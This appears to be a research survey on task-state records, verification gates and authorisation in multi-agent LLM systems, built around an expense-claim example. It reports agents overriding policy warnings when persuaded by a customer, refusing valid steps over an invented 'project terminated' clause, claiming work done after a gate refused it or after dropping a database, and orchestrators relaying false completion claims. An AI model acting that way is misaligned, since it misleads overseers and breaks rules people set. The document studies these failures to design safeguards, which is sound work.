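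Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome were successes, or 99.5%. This figure counts checks rather than tasks, so a task that the verifier blocks once and later accepts contributes two events. Of the 1,801 recorded events, 1,762 came from a single burst of reporting and only 17 came from production work. The verifier accepted nine of those 17 and blocked eight. The records give only a generic reason for the blocks, so it is unclear whether the verifier stopped false claims or delayed good work.

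Of the 69 production tasks in the data, 11 had at least one verification event. Four tasks had a record of completion, and all four had been through verification. Nguyen and Tran don't calculate what share of eligible tasks the gate covered, because they couldn't establish which tasks were ready for completion. They also had no comparison without the gate and didn't measure its latency or cost. They claim only that the gate leaves a record of completion decisions that people can inspect.

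Nguyen and Tran ran an automated rule checker alongside the verifier without giving it any authority. It flagged 518 of 2,044 cases as blocked or risky, but only two of those were actually blocked. If the checker had controlled admissions, it would have held up a quarter of the cases, almost all without a confirmed reason, so they kept it advisory. Refusing whenever there is doubt prevents some false completions, but it also holds up valid cases when the doubt is unjustified.

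### Task status in the Agent2Agent protocol

A company can put its own agents behind a verifier, but it also has to work with other companies' agents. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for passing tasks between such agents. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses "client" for the side that requests the work and "server", or "remote agent", for the side that does it. If the company's orchestrator asks a bank's agent to pay claim 1047, the orchestrator is the client and the bank's agent is the server.

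The remote agent writes the task's status. For example, under a version of the specification published by Google in 2025, an agent that needs more credentials should move the task to an "auth-required" state and describe what it needs. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page on tasks defines a similar set of states, including "submitted", "working", "input required", "completed", "failed" and "canceled", the last three of which are final.

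"Completed" is therefore a self-report in a standard vocabulary. The vocabulary makes the status easy for the client's software to interpret, but it doesn't provide evidence that the work happened, and neither does storing the status in a database. Pydantic's documentation for FastA2A, a library for A2A, describes a storage component with a function that takes a task's identifier and its new state. The component keeps the status for later requests, but the caller sets the status.

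The client has few ways to contradict the remote agent. The *A2A Agent Task* documentation for Datalite's A2A client lists operations for starting or continuing work, reading the remote task's state and requesting cancellation. Datalite also requires approval before its client uses a new address or skill that a remote agent advertises. The approval step controls which agents the company deals with, but it does not ensure that their reports are true.

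The company can disagree with a remote agent only if it keeps its own record. When the bank's agent reports "completed", the company's orchestrator could check the company's account and leave claim 1047 at "awaiting confirmation" until the transfer appears there. If the transfer bounces a day later, the remote task stays "completed" because that state is terminal. The company can then reopen the claim in its own task list, or the orchestrator can send the bank's agent a new task.

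### Delays, rigid schemas and a single writer

Writing to a log takes well under a millisecond in OpenHands, but the surrounding checks can add more overhead. dos Santos Filho estimates that ESAA's message format adds 200 to 500 tokens to each model call. In one PatchBoard run that used 40,300 tokens, the schema and the workers' extracts took up 600, writing the blueprint took 2,800, and the verifier and repairs took 4,700. Together they made up a fifth of the total, although other systems also use tokens for planning and checking.

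Recomputing the state takes longer as the log grows. The longest conversation in the OpenHands measurements had 358 events, so those results are weak evidence of how a log that runs for years would perform. ActiveGraph would replay a run of a million events in full. The usual remedy is to save the computed state periodically and replay only the later events, but then someone has to make sure the saved copy is correct.

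Schemas cause a different problem when a real case doesn't fit them. Suppose a manager agrees to reimburse $60 of the $100, but the schema allows only "approved" or "rejected". The agent recording the decision can only enter something false or nothing. A free-text field would let the agent explain, but ordinary code can't check the explanation. Zhang, Shi and colleagues warn that a schema with too few options can block useful work, while one that permits too much weakens the separation between roles. The company can add a "partly approved" status later, but old events keep their format, so the code has to handle both versions or convert the old events.

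A single writer is also a single point of failure. If the kernel or sequencer stops, no agent can commit anything. Running copies on several servers protects against a crash, but not against a mistake in the validation rules that all the copies share. ESAA's verification command wouldn't catch such a mistake. It would replay the wrongly accepted event with the same code and produce the same wrong task list, so the hashes would match.

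A complete log also collects sensitive material, including invoices and rejected drafts that would otherwise disappear. Zhang, Shi and colleagues recommend access controls, limits on how long companies keep the data, and ways to redact it. Redaction conflicts with the rule that nobody edits the log. A company can avoid this conflict by keeping the invoice in separate storage and putting only a reference and a hash of the file in the log. It can then delete the invoice and still have a record of the payment.

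### Actions that the log can't undo

Suppose the system crashes after it logs the payment request (entry 3 in the example) but before it logs a receipt. When it restarts, it correctly recomputes the status as "payment requested", but the log doesn't record whether the service made the payment. The employee may get $200 if the system repeats the request, or nothing if it assumes the payment succeeded.

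In the follow-up paper, Nakajima treats a point between a request and its outcome as unsafe to continue from. Of the 317,296 points in the public logs, 36,251 (11%) fell between a model request and its response. Another 120,969 (38%) were safe to continue from only if the software reused a recorded response instead of repeating the call. The logs also contained 121 real forks, but none crossed an action with outside effects, such as a payment, so they don't show how forking works in that case.

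A remote service can also carry out part of an operation before it reports an error, so the software has to query the ledger even after a logged failure. A service that recognises duplicate requests won't pay twice, but its second reply may have a different reference number or timestamp, so the software can't rely on that reply to match the missing receipt exactly.

Forking has a similar limit. A developer can copy the log up to the approval and try a different policy from there. The new log contains no payment, but the employee still has the $100. If the fork is connected to the real payment service, it may pay her again.

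Actions that never enter the log are the hardest to deal with. ActiveGraph requires behaviours to contact the outside world only through its own functions, which record each response, but it doesn't enforce this rule in advance. A developer could write a behaviour that calls the bank directly, and it would appear to work. Nakajima offers ActiveGraph's strict replay as the way to detect violations. Strict replay runs the behaviours again and compares the new events with the old ones. Because the direct call to the bank has no recorded response, the check itself could send the payment a second time.

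## Controlled experiments on displaying, enforcing and authorising state changes

Two sets of experiments isolate the effect of enforcement better than the PatchBoard comparison does, because they change fewer things at a time. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang and colleagues varied how the task list reached the agent while keeping the model, the plan and the user's requests the same. Zhu and colleagues studied authorisation by varying who had signed a claim and comparing what agents requested with what a tool carried out.

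### A task list that only receipts can change

Zhang and colleagues write the task state as G = (V, E, σ, α):

- V is the set of steps.
- E is the set of prerequisites. A pair (u, v) in E means that step v requires step u.
- σ gives each step a status: TODO, BLOCKED, DONE or CANCELLED.
- α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly ordered the agent to repeat.

For claim 1047, V might contain "submit", "approve" and "pay", and E would make each step depend on the one before. "Pay" is BLOCKED until the approval arrives, then TODO, then DONE. The step enters α only if someone orders a second payment, for example because the bank reversed the first.

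In the main experiment, a simulated user gives the agent a procurement plan and then sends it 44 messages. Each step has a completion code that appears only in the plan, and each request has a new work-order number. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line containing the code and the number, which the software accepts as a receipt. In this test, writing the line is the action, so the agent can't write a receipt for a step it hasn't carried out, whereas a payment agent could write "paid" without paying.

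The user asks for steps out of order and cancels one partway through. Some messages are traps, such as a request for a step whose prerequisites are unfinished or a repeat request for a finished step. One message is a legitimate order to redo a step. An episode succeeds only if the agent carries out every eligible request exactly once, obeys the redo order and does nothing else. A single duplicate therefore fails the whole episode, which is appropriate if the duplicate is a payment.

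### From transcript to gate

Zhang and colleagues compared four conditions:

- **Raw transcript:** the agent sees the plan and the conversation, and has to work out the status of each step.
- **Checklist:** the software adds an accurate list of statuses to every message from the user.
- **Directive:** the software identifies the step that the message concerns and adds one instruction, such as "already DONE, do not redo". The agent can disobey.
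- **Enforcement gate:** the software adds the same instruction and also refuses to record a step that is blocked, cancelled, or done without an order to repeat it.

In the directive and gate conditions, the agent's own model extracts the task list from the plan. Another call to the model, the *matcher*, identifies which step each message refers to. The checklist comes directly from the program that generated the episode, so it doesn't have the errors that these model calls can introduce.

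The table gives success rates for ten-step plans, with 128 episodes per cell. "Reasoning" means the model writes out its reasoning before each reply.

| | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Same runs, lenient scoring | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directive | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
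| Enforcement gate | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The main scoring counts any current code and work-order number as an execution, even if the agent quotes them while refusing to act. The lenient scoring counts these quotes only as citations, and the checklist does much better under it. The differences between adjacent rows for the checklist, the directive and the gate are also no longer statistically significant.

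A version with real tools avoids the ambiguity, because an agent either calls a tool or doesn't. Over 50 episodes per condition, Qwen3-235B scored 0.34, 0.62, 0.96 and 0.98. The directive again scored far higher than the checklist. The gate refused no calls in those episodes, so the instruction probably accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

The gate's score of 0.98 in the main experiment measures the accuracy of its task list. A program with no memory that tries to execute every request scores 0.99 behind the same gate, so an agent can reach 0.98 without understanding the task.

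### A finished step mentioned again

In one episode that shows how the conditions differ, Qwen3-235B obtained an insurance certificate under work order #W1941 at turn 15. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new number, #W7375, but did not tell it to redo the step. Under the plan, the agent was to perform each step once and, if the user mentioned a finished step again, confirm that it was done.

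With the raw transcript, the agent booked the certificate again. With the checklist, it wrote that the step was "already marked DONE" but still booked the certificate again. With the directive, it replied that it had completed the step under #W1941 and that no further action was needed. In the gate condition, it cited the old receipt, so there was no new booking for the gate to block.

Zhang and colleagues then replayed 248 such moments, changing one thing at a time. Qwen3-235B repeated the finished step in 21% of its replies with the transcript alone, 10% with the checklist in the user's message, and 1% with the directive in the user's message. Moving the checklist to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, removed its benefit.

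In a separate pass with random sampling turned off, the model repeated the step 52 times. In 42 of those replies, it checked that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without mentioning that the step was already done. A payment agent that did the same would confirm that claim 1047 has an approval and pay it a second time.

### An unchecked ledger against an accurate checklist

In another condition, the agent's own unchecked status ledger replaced the checklist. The ledger scored 0.70 and the accurate checklist 0.55. On plans with 15 steps and more prerequisites, the ledger scored 0.79 and the checklist 0.59.

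Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a status affects the model's later behaviour more than reading one. The replayed moments partly support this. Rewriting the agent's earlier booking reply as ordinary prose raised the rate of repeats from 21% to 36%, and deleting the reply raised it to 79%. The model seems to have relied on its earlier reply as evidence that the step was done.

Two memory systems gave a similar result when each added stored information to the full transcript on the ten-step plans. One retrieved past exchanges word for word and raised success from 0.38 to 0.67. The other, Mem0, stores facts restated by a model and reached only 0.43, which is not a statistically significant gain. When the agent repeated a finished step, Mem0's restatements on that turn often included the step and its receipt number.

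But the ledger didn't work simply by reminding the agent. On the ten-step plans, the agent repeated a step in response to a trap 26 times, and in 24 of those cases its own ledger already marked the step as DONE. Under lenient scoring, the lead almost disappears, at 0.81 against 0.79 on the ten-step plans and 0.80 against 0.77 on the longer ones, so much of the difference comes from how often the agent quoted a code while declining to act.

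The result supports letting agents keep working notes, but it is weak evidence for making those notes authoritative. The agent gained nothing by marking an unfinished step as DONE, so the experiment didn't test whether it would do so if its training rewarded completion. A company could ask the payment agent to write down what it has done and still change the official status of claim 1047 only when there is a receipt, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

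### What reasoning changed

Reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's score with the raw transcript from 0.38 to 0.80 on the ten-step plans, and none of the differences between neighbouring conditions remained significant. On the longer plans, the checklist still raised success from 0.63 to 0.88, but the directive and the gate were about equally good.

The improvement depended on the plan stating that each step happens once. Without that rule, Qwen3-235B scored only 0.29 with reasoning and the raw transcript. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes without the rule and all 32 with it, on the same schedule of requests. A company should tell its payment agent that a second message about a claim is not an order to pay again. That sentence is easy to add, and a capable reasoning model may then need little further help with duplicates.

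Reasoning also introduced a different error, in which agents refused steps that the software had instructed them to execute. Across the Qwen3-235B gate runs, 12 of the 17 such refusals came from the reasoning version, and nine of those 12 cited a "project terminated" clause that didn't exist. A gate that blocks wrong payments can't make an agent send a correct one, so the orchestrator also needs a way to detect overdue payments.

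### When the gate's own record is wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the gate depends on its task list by inserting errors into the list at random. An average of 0.8 errors per episode reduced the success rate from 0.98 to 0.72, 1.9 reduced it to 0.41, and 6.5 reduced it to 0.06. When a false DONE was the only error, the episode failed in all 12 cases. The agent usually obeyed the mistaken instruction and left the step undone, so the gate had nothing to refuse. For claim 1047, a false DONE would leave the employee unpaid, and an obedient agent would tell her that the company had already paid.

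These errors did not affect the log of accepted receipts. In an offline check, the researchers rebuilt the list of finished steps from that log and recovered the correct decision in 409 of 417 cases. This result supports recomputing a task list from an event log, although the log can't restore a missing prerequisite.

Misreading a request can be just as damaging. When another model reworded the user's requests, the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to 98%, mostly because it matched "the major equipment acquisition" to a different equipment step instead of "place the main equipment order". The gate's success fell from 1.00 to 0.78 and the directive's from 0.92 to 0.58, because one wrong instruction is enough to fail an episode. The raw transcript and checklist conditions showed no significant change. A reimbursement system can avoid most of this risk by requiring a claim number in every payment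 request, so no model has to infer which claim the employee means.

The gate could also produce false successes. In one set of runs with Qwen3.6-35B, it refused 86 bookings, and 70 of the agent's replies still read as though the work was complete. The agent learned of the refusal only at the next turn, after the user had seen the reply. When the software reported the refusal within the same turn and let the agent write a new reply, none of the replies in 89 refused turns read as though the work was complete.

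A correct task list can still allow actions that nobody requested. In the version with tools, when asked for a blocked step, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes completed the prerequisites and then the step. Each call was allowed when the agent made it. A gate that also refused unrequested steps stopped this and raised success from 0.88 to 0.96, although with 50 episodes the increase could be due to chance.

The tools in this test never failed, so their receipts are more reliable than those of many real services. A return code shows only that a program ended. *RECEIPT* (2026) describes a migration script that drops a database and returns 0, the usual code for success, while the agent reports that the rows "are still present".

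### Airline rules that code can check

Zhang and colleagues also placed a gate in front of the tools in the airline part of τ²-bench, which checks the final database after a simulated customer-service conversation. The airline's policy warns that the booking software doesn't enforce the cancellation rules. The agent's model converted the policy into 16 rules, and before each change the gate checked the proposed call against the rules and the database.

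Qwen3-235B played both the agent and the customer in 100 conversations per condition. A "wrong change" in the table is any database change that isn't in the benchmark's reference solution.

| | Conversations passed | Conversations with a wrong change | Rule-breaking changes executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.39 | 54% | 26 |
| Relevant state shown | 0.52 | 38% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 0.49 | 44% | 8 |
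| Gate | 0.54 | 35% | 0 |

The gate raised the pass rate by 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 26 points. Showing the state did almost as well, and the data don't show which is better. The last column shows a clearer difference. In one conversation with overridable warnings, the customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and the agent overrode the warning "as a goodwill gesture". Agents could not override the gate, even if a customer persuaded them to try.

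With Qwen3.6-35B, the pass rate was 0.73 without the gate and 0.755 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. This model attempted a rule-breaking change in only 3.5% of its conversations, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. In most of its errors, the policy allowed the change but the agent got the flight, payment method or passenger details wrong, which a rule about who may cancel can't detect.

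Other work has used similar gates on the same benchmark. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that read-only checks before each change improved results on the airline tasks, and did so again in a separate replication set. *LedgerAgent* (2026) combines a gate with a ledger that the model can read. Only successful read calls update the ledger, so the agent must query the new state after making a change. The ledger would therefore show claim 1047 as paid only after a query found the payment, not when the payment service replied "accepted".

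Automatically translating a policy into rules is a weak point. Before the experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared their rules with the benchmark's reference solutions and corrected two kinds of rule. A new set that they generated from the same policy without those corrections would have blocked 10 of the 49 changes in those solutions. Most of the excess blocking came from variation between translations, and on these tasks none came from omitting the corrections.

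*NOMOS* (2026), another system for turning written policies into gates, found a rule that passed every check of its logic but prohibited a call made in 49 of 96 successful runs. This doesn't prove the rule wrong, since a successful run can include an improper call, but it is a good reason for a person to inspect the rule. Similarly, a company could run last year's properly paid claims through a new expense rule before enforcing it.

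### PM-Bench and fallible judgements

A gate works well when the database contains the answer. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests a harder kind of decision, prospective memory, which means remembering to do something at the right moment. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, chooses an everyday activity and decides which of its planned tasks are due. Some tasks depend on an event in the scene, and others depend on the clock, an email inbox or another source that the agent has to query. Messages during the week cancel, reschedule or alter some tasks.

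The score, Set-F1, penalises both missed tasks and wrong selections:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due tasks that the agent selected, FP the number of selected tasks that weren't due, and FN the number of due tasks it missed. An agent that correctly selects 50 of the 81 scored tasks and makes 10 wrong selections scores 100/(100 + 10 + 31), or 0.71.

In one of Liu and Gabriel's conditions, a to-do ledger written by the agent raised the average score across eight models from 0.600 to 0.628 and reduced wrong selections from 199 to 134. A coordinator with three specialist subagents scored much lower, at 0.452, and chose the wrong actions despite having more information. It made 1,661 queries, compared with 106 for the single agent, so a lack of checking wasn't its main problem.

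Zhang and colleagues ran their own conditions on this benchmark and added a second kind of gate. The *judgement gate* blocks the selection of a task unless the matcher has found evidence that the task is due. The *status gate* blocks only tasks that the record lists as done or cancelled. The scores are averages of four runs.

| | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
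| Ledger written by the agent | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Judgement gate | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Status gate | 0.72 | 0.66 |

With Qwen3.6-35B, the matcher recognised only 37% of the due tasks. The judgement gate refused about 22 selections per run, about 17 of them correct. The agent would have done better without help. With Qwen3-235B, the judgement gate refused fewer than two selections per run, because the agent mostly selected what the matcher had announced, including the matcher's mistakes.

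The checklist did best with Qwen3-235B because it listed the condition for each task, and the agent stopped acting when no condition held. The agent's false alarms fell from about eight per run to one. The checklist also beat the agent's own ledger here, perhaps because the ledger missed updates during a long week. But the checklist didn't prompt the agent to look for hidden information, and the agent still missed all 15 tasks that depended on sources such as email. All these runs used the same simulated week, so the ranking might change with different tasks.

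The two benchmarks suggest handling two decisions about claim 1047 differently. Code can check whether the ledger already contains a payment, so a gate should enforce the result. Deciding whether a manager's "fine by me" refers to this claim requires interpreting language. If a model makes that decision and a gate enforces it, every misreading blocks a valid payment or releases an invalid one. Asking the manager to sign the claim itself would let code check for approval instead.

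### Delivering, authorising and executing

Zhu and colleagues represent the path to a signed payment with three structures. The communication graph specifies who can deliver messages to whom. The authorisation hypergraph lists the sets of signers who can approve an action. The execution graph specifies who can request the action and whether the tool checks a proof of approval first. The orchestrator may deliver the managers' approval of claim 1047 without being able to sign it, and the payment agent may request the payment without being able to approve it.

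Write x for the action, π for the proof, S(π) for the distinct people whose signatures on it are authentic, and 𝒬ₓ for the collection of signer sets that are sufficient to authorise x. The tool's check is:

Verifyₓ(π) = Bindₓ(π) ∧ Fresh(π) ∧ (some Q in 𝒬ₓ is contained in S(π))

Bind requires the proof to match the exact claim, action and scope, and Fresh requires it to be recent. Suppose the managers are Maria, Omar and Priya. Under a one-signer rule, any one of them can approve the $100, so the sufficient sets are {Maria}, {Omar} and {Priya}. Under a two-of-three rule, they are {Maria, Omar}, {Maria, Priya} and {Omar, Priya}. A fresh proof with only Maria's signature passes under the first rule but fails under the second. It still fails if she signs twice, because she counts only once in S(π).

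The *authority cut* is the size of the smallest sufficient set:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all Q in 𝒬ₓ

The cut is the smallest number of signers an attacker must compromise to obtain a valid proof of a false claim. It is 1 under the one-signer rule and 2 under the two-of-three rule. If the company adds an exception that lets the finance director approve claims alone, the cut falls to 1, however many managers the normal route requires.

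This holds only if each signer controls its own unforgeable credential and honest signers don't approve unsupported false claims. If all three approving agents share a key, compromising one is enough. A second signature also adds little if the approving agents are copies of one model, since the same doctored invoice may mislead both.

### What agents requested and what the tool committed

Zhu and colleagues gave agents pairs of tasks in which the same claim was true in one version and false in the other. The agents couldn't see which version they were in. In one experiment, the proof was invalid and a tool checked it before acting. For each model, 240 trials combined an invalid proof with a false claim:

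| Model | Requested the action | Tool committed the action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because every action had to pass a check that rejects invalid proofs, so the experimental finding is what the models requested. A company that looked only at its payment ledger would see no difference between Claude and Llama, but Llama would be much more likely to cause a loss if someone later connected a payment tool without the check.

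The models could react to some defects in the text of a proof, such as an old date, but not to a cryptographic defect that only the tool could inspect. In another test of ten kinds of defect, only reuse of an out-of-date proof greatly reduced requests in at least three of the four models. The reduction was 73 percentage points for GPT-5.4 but only 3 for Llama. After a refusal in the main gate experiment, the agent received the true state and another turn. It chose a safe next step, such as asking for confirmation, in all 257 cases, but because it had been told the true state, it no longer had to infer whether the claim was true.

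### Valid signatures on a false claim

Another experiment used Llama as the agent and simulated compromised signers. Across 80 tasks, the tool never committed an action on a false claim when the number of compromised signers was below the authority cut, but always did when the number reached the cut. In those cases the proof met the company's policy, so the gate worked as designed but allowed a wrong payment.

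*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its scheme for signed decisions. Anyone with a valid key can sign a malicious decision, and the signature will verify. The scheme can require signatures from several people, which makes such a decision harder to authorise but doesn't test whether its factual basis is true.

The 0% and 100% rates are weak evidence about how agents behave. Claude and Nemotron produced correctly formatted answers in the pilot but failed tests of expected behaviour, so Zhu and colleagues excluded them. That left only Llama, which was selected partly because it behaved as the experiment required. Its 0% rate below the cut also doesn't mean it generally avoids requesting actions that lack approval, since it requested more than half of the actions in the trials with invalid proofs.

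In an earlier experiment, Nemotron requested 40% to 50% of the actions on false claims even when no signer was compromised and no valid proof of the claim could exist. Claude requested none in that situation, but under the two-of-three rule it also requested only 0.8% of the justified actions. A stricter approval rule may therefore protect the company while leaving many employees unpaid. The authority cut measures how hard it is to obtain a false approval and doesn't predict what an agent will do with one.

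### More trust in true and false claims alike

Authentication can also make an agent act more readily. In 24 tasks, Zhu and colleagues compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated source that had delegated authority to approve the action. When the claim was false, authentication raised the rate of requests by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude and 33 to 38 for Nemotron. The increases for true claims were similar, and the rates for true and false claims never differed by more than 4.2 points.

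The agents could not tell true claims from false ones, because they saw the same message in both cases. The result therefore measures how much they relied on the credentials. In a company whose managers are usually right, relying more on their credentials would lead to more correct payments than wrong ones. But a thief with a manager's credentials would benefit from the same trust.

This comparison changed both the source's identity and its authority, so it can't isolate the effect of a verified name. A later test with 60 tasks presented a verified identity that had no authority to approve the action. Claude still requested no actions and Llama still requested 98.3% of them on false claims. Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to zero on false claims and from 57% to zero on true ones. Adding metadata that conveyed no authority raised Nemotron's rate to 83% for both, so its response to the verified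 name may have had little to do with identity.

Zhu and colleagues propose combining authenticated sources, approvals tied to a specific action and an independent check of the facts. They didn't test the combination. They attempted an experiment covering the whole path but excluded it because some of the intermediate agents' messages had the wrong format.

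## When a language model keeps or relays the record

In the experiments on gates and signatures, ordinary code held the official record, and a model could at most request a change. Many multi-agent systems instead use a language model as the orchestrator. It reads the workers' messages, decides which steps are finished and writes the summary that other components rely on. The orchestrator can catch errors that would otherwise reach the final result, but it can also introduce its own errors or drop the warning that nobody has checked a claim.

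### What a central checker can add

Suppose five worker agents each read one document in an expense report, and each has a 10% chance of misreading it. If a program joins their answers without checking them, the report contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Now suppose an orchestrator checks every answer and catches 75% of the errors. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a formula for n workers with error rate p and a checker that catches a fraction d of their errors:

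P(error in the result) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With n = 5, p = 0.1 and d = 0.75, the probability falls to 12%.

The formula assumes that the workers' errors are independent and that the checker adds none. A language model may break the second assumption by changing a correct amount while combining the answers. If it independently spoils 10% of the reports, the error rate rises from 12% to 21%. If it spoils about a third of them, checking no longer reduces the error rate.

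Banu divides the error rate of the whole result by that of one worker and calls the ratio *error amplification*. In this example it is 4.1 without the checker and 1.2 with it. But one worker reads only one of the five documents. A single agent that read all five with the same accuracy would also make at least one error 41% of the time, so the amplification here comes from the number of documents, not the number of agents. Testing whether dividing the work causes more errors requires giving the same whole task to one agent and to several.

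### Two measures of error amplification

Kim and colleagues made that comparison. The current version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and an architecture. The five architectures are a single agent and independent, decentralised, centralised and hybrid teams. The nine models include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every architecture had the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

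Their most striking figures are *trace-level* amplification factors. These estimate, from the tokens in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause.

| Architecture | Trace-level factor | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The 17.2 does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as one agent. That would be impossible, since the single agent already failed more than half of the tasks. Kim and colleagues report the ratio of failure rates separately, as a *task-level* factor:

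A = (1 − the team's success rate) / (1 − the single agent's success rate)

They put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates on the six benchmarks give similar or smaller values:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
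| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Averaged over the six, the single agent failed 54.5% of the time, the independent agents 62% and the centralised teams 56%. Relative to the single agent, the task-level factors are about 1.14 for independent agents and 1.03 for centralised teams. Adding an orchestrator removed most of the extra failures seen with independent agents, but on average the centralised teams did no better than a single agent.

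The paper's regression also gives little evidence that the trace-level factor causes failure. The factor had no significant effect once the regression accounted for other features of coordination. This is a weak test because each architecture has the same value of the factor on every benchmark, which leaves only five values to compare.

More direct evidence that checking helps comes from the three architectures where an orchestrator or other agents review the work. Their rate of factual errors was 22.7% lower on average than a single agent's, and 31.4% lower in financial analysis, where numerical outputs are easier to verify. If the checker in the five-document example removed only 22.7% of errors, the chance of an error in the report would fall from 41% to 33%, not to 12%.

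### Tasks that one agent does better

The PlanCraft benchmark shows how an orchestrator can make things worse. In one task, a single agent crafted a diorite wall by looking up the recipe and moving the diorite onto the crafting grid. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had a necessary job. All four multi-agent architectures did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent on PlanCraft.

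In financial analysis, by contrast, success rose by 81% because the parts of the task were largely separate. One agent could study news and regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

The fixed computing budget explains part of the difference, because tokens that agents spend on messages aren't available for the task. A company willing to pay for more computation might lose less performance. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They consider this their best-supported finding. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models will pass that threshold on more tasks.

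Claim 1047 resembles the diorite wall more than the financial analysis, because payment depends on approval and approval depends on the invoice. A company therefore shouldn't expect a team of agents to process it more accurately than one agent would. It may still want a separate payment agent so that the agent reading invoices has no access to the bank account. Because the steps follow a fixed order, ordinary code can do the orchestrator's job.

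### How often the orchestrator is at fault

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute most failures to the orchestrator, the component that is supposed to catch them. They ran four systems for online research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval, each with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. People then read the failed runs and classified each as an orchestrator failure (an error in planning or assigning work) or an executor failure (an error in using a tool). The orchestrator was responsible for 67.7% of failures on average, ranging from 63.8% in web browsing to 79.0% in document retrieval.

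This figure is less reliable than it looks because the paper doesn't report how many failures the annotators classified, how many annotators there were or how often they agreed. Using only two labels also hides shared responsibility. Suppose the payment agent misreads a tool's error message and reports "paid", and the orchestrator closes claim 1047 without querying the ledger. Both agents contributed to the failure, but an annotator has to blame one of them.

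*Recognize Your Orchestrator* acknowledges part of this problem. An orchestrator can often work around a worker's error by rearranging the remaining steps, but this makes its own job harder. If it later loses track of the task, the failure counts against the orchestrator even though a worker made the original error.

One of the paper's experiments supports this explanation. The researchers measured how uncertain the orchestrator was about which worker to call next and fitted a curve to how that uncertainty changed during a run. Replacing the workers' outputs with correct information reduced the curve's parameter for the size of the initial swings from 3.16 to 0.49. Much of the orchestrator's uncertainty therefore seems to have come from the workers' outputs.

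The researchers also tested newer models as orchestrators on 679 constructed tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97 out of 100 for detecting and recovering from workers' errors but 66 for faithfulness, which measures whether an orchestrator understands and uses the workers' outputs accurately. All the models scored between 58 and 70 for faithfulness. An orchestrator may therefore notice when a worker's search fails but still misstate the results of other searches.

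With less reasoning, GPT-5 completed 30% of individual steps correctly instead of 25%, and used about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports, although the comparison doesn't test this. But in the procurement experiments, reasoning made it much easier for a single agent to keep track of finished steps, so the value of reasoning may depend on how much other text the model has to handle.

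Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator outperformed teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator on BrowseComp-Plus, in all three model families. This suggests that the orchestrator is not the main bottleneck. However, the benchmark depends heavily on finding information, which is the workers' job, so the result might not apply to tasks where planning is the hard part.

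In the failure analysis, orchestrators lost track of the task state and then repeated steps or stopped too early. Keeping the task list in ordinary code directly addresses that failure.

### When a worker's claim becomes the orchestrator's

An orchestrator can also track every step correctly and still relay a subagent's false claim. Smyth and colleagues noted this risk, drawing on Anthropic's documentation of Claude Opus 5. If the orchestrator repeats a payment agent's false "paid", the employee or the finance director may take the message as a second confirmation.

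Banu uses a result from information theory, the *data processing inequality*, to describe what a handoff can do. Let R be what happened at the payment service, W what the payment agent knows about it and M the message it sends. If the orchestrator sees only M, then:

I(M; R) ≤ I(W; R)

The *mutual information* I(X; Y) measures how much knowing one of X and Y reduces uncertainty about the other. Rewriting a message can preserve or lose information about the payment, but can't add any. Reasoning about the word "paid" gives the orchestrator no more evidence from the payment service than the payment agent passed on. It can learn more only from another source, such as the ledger.

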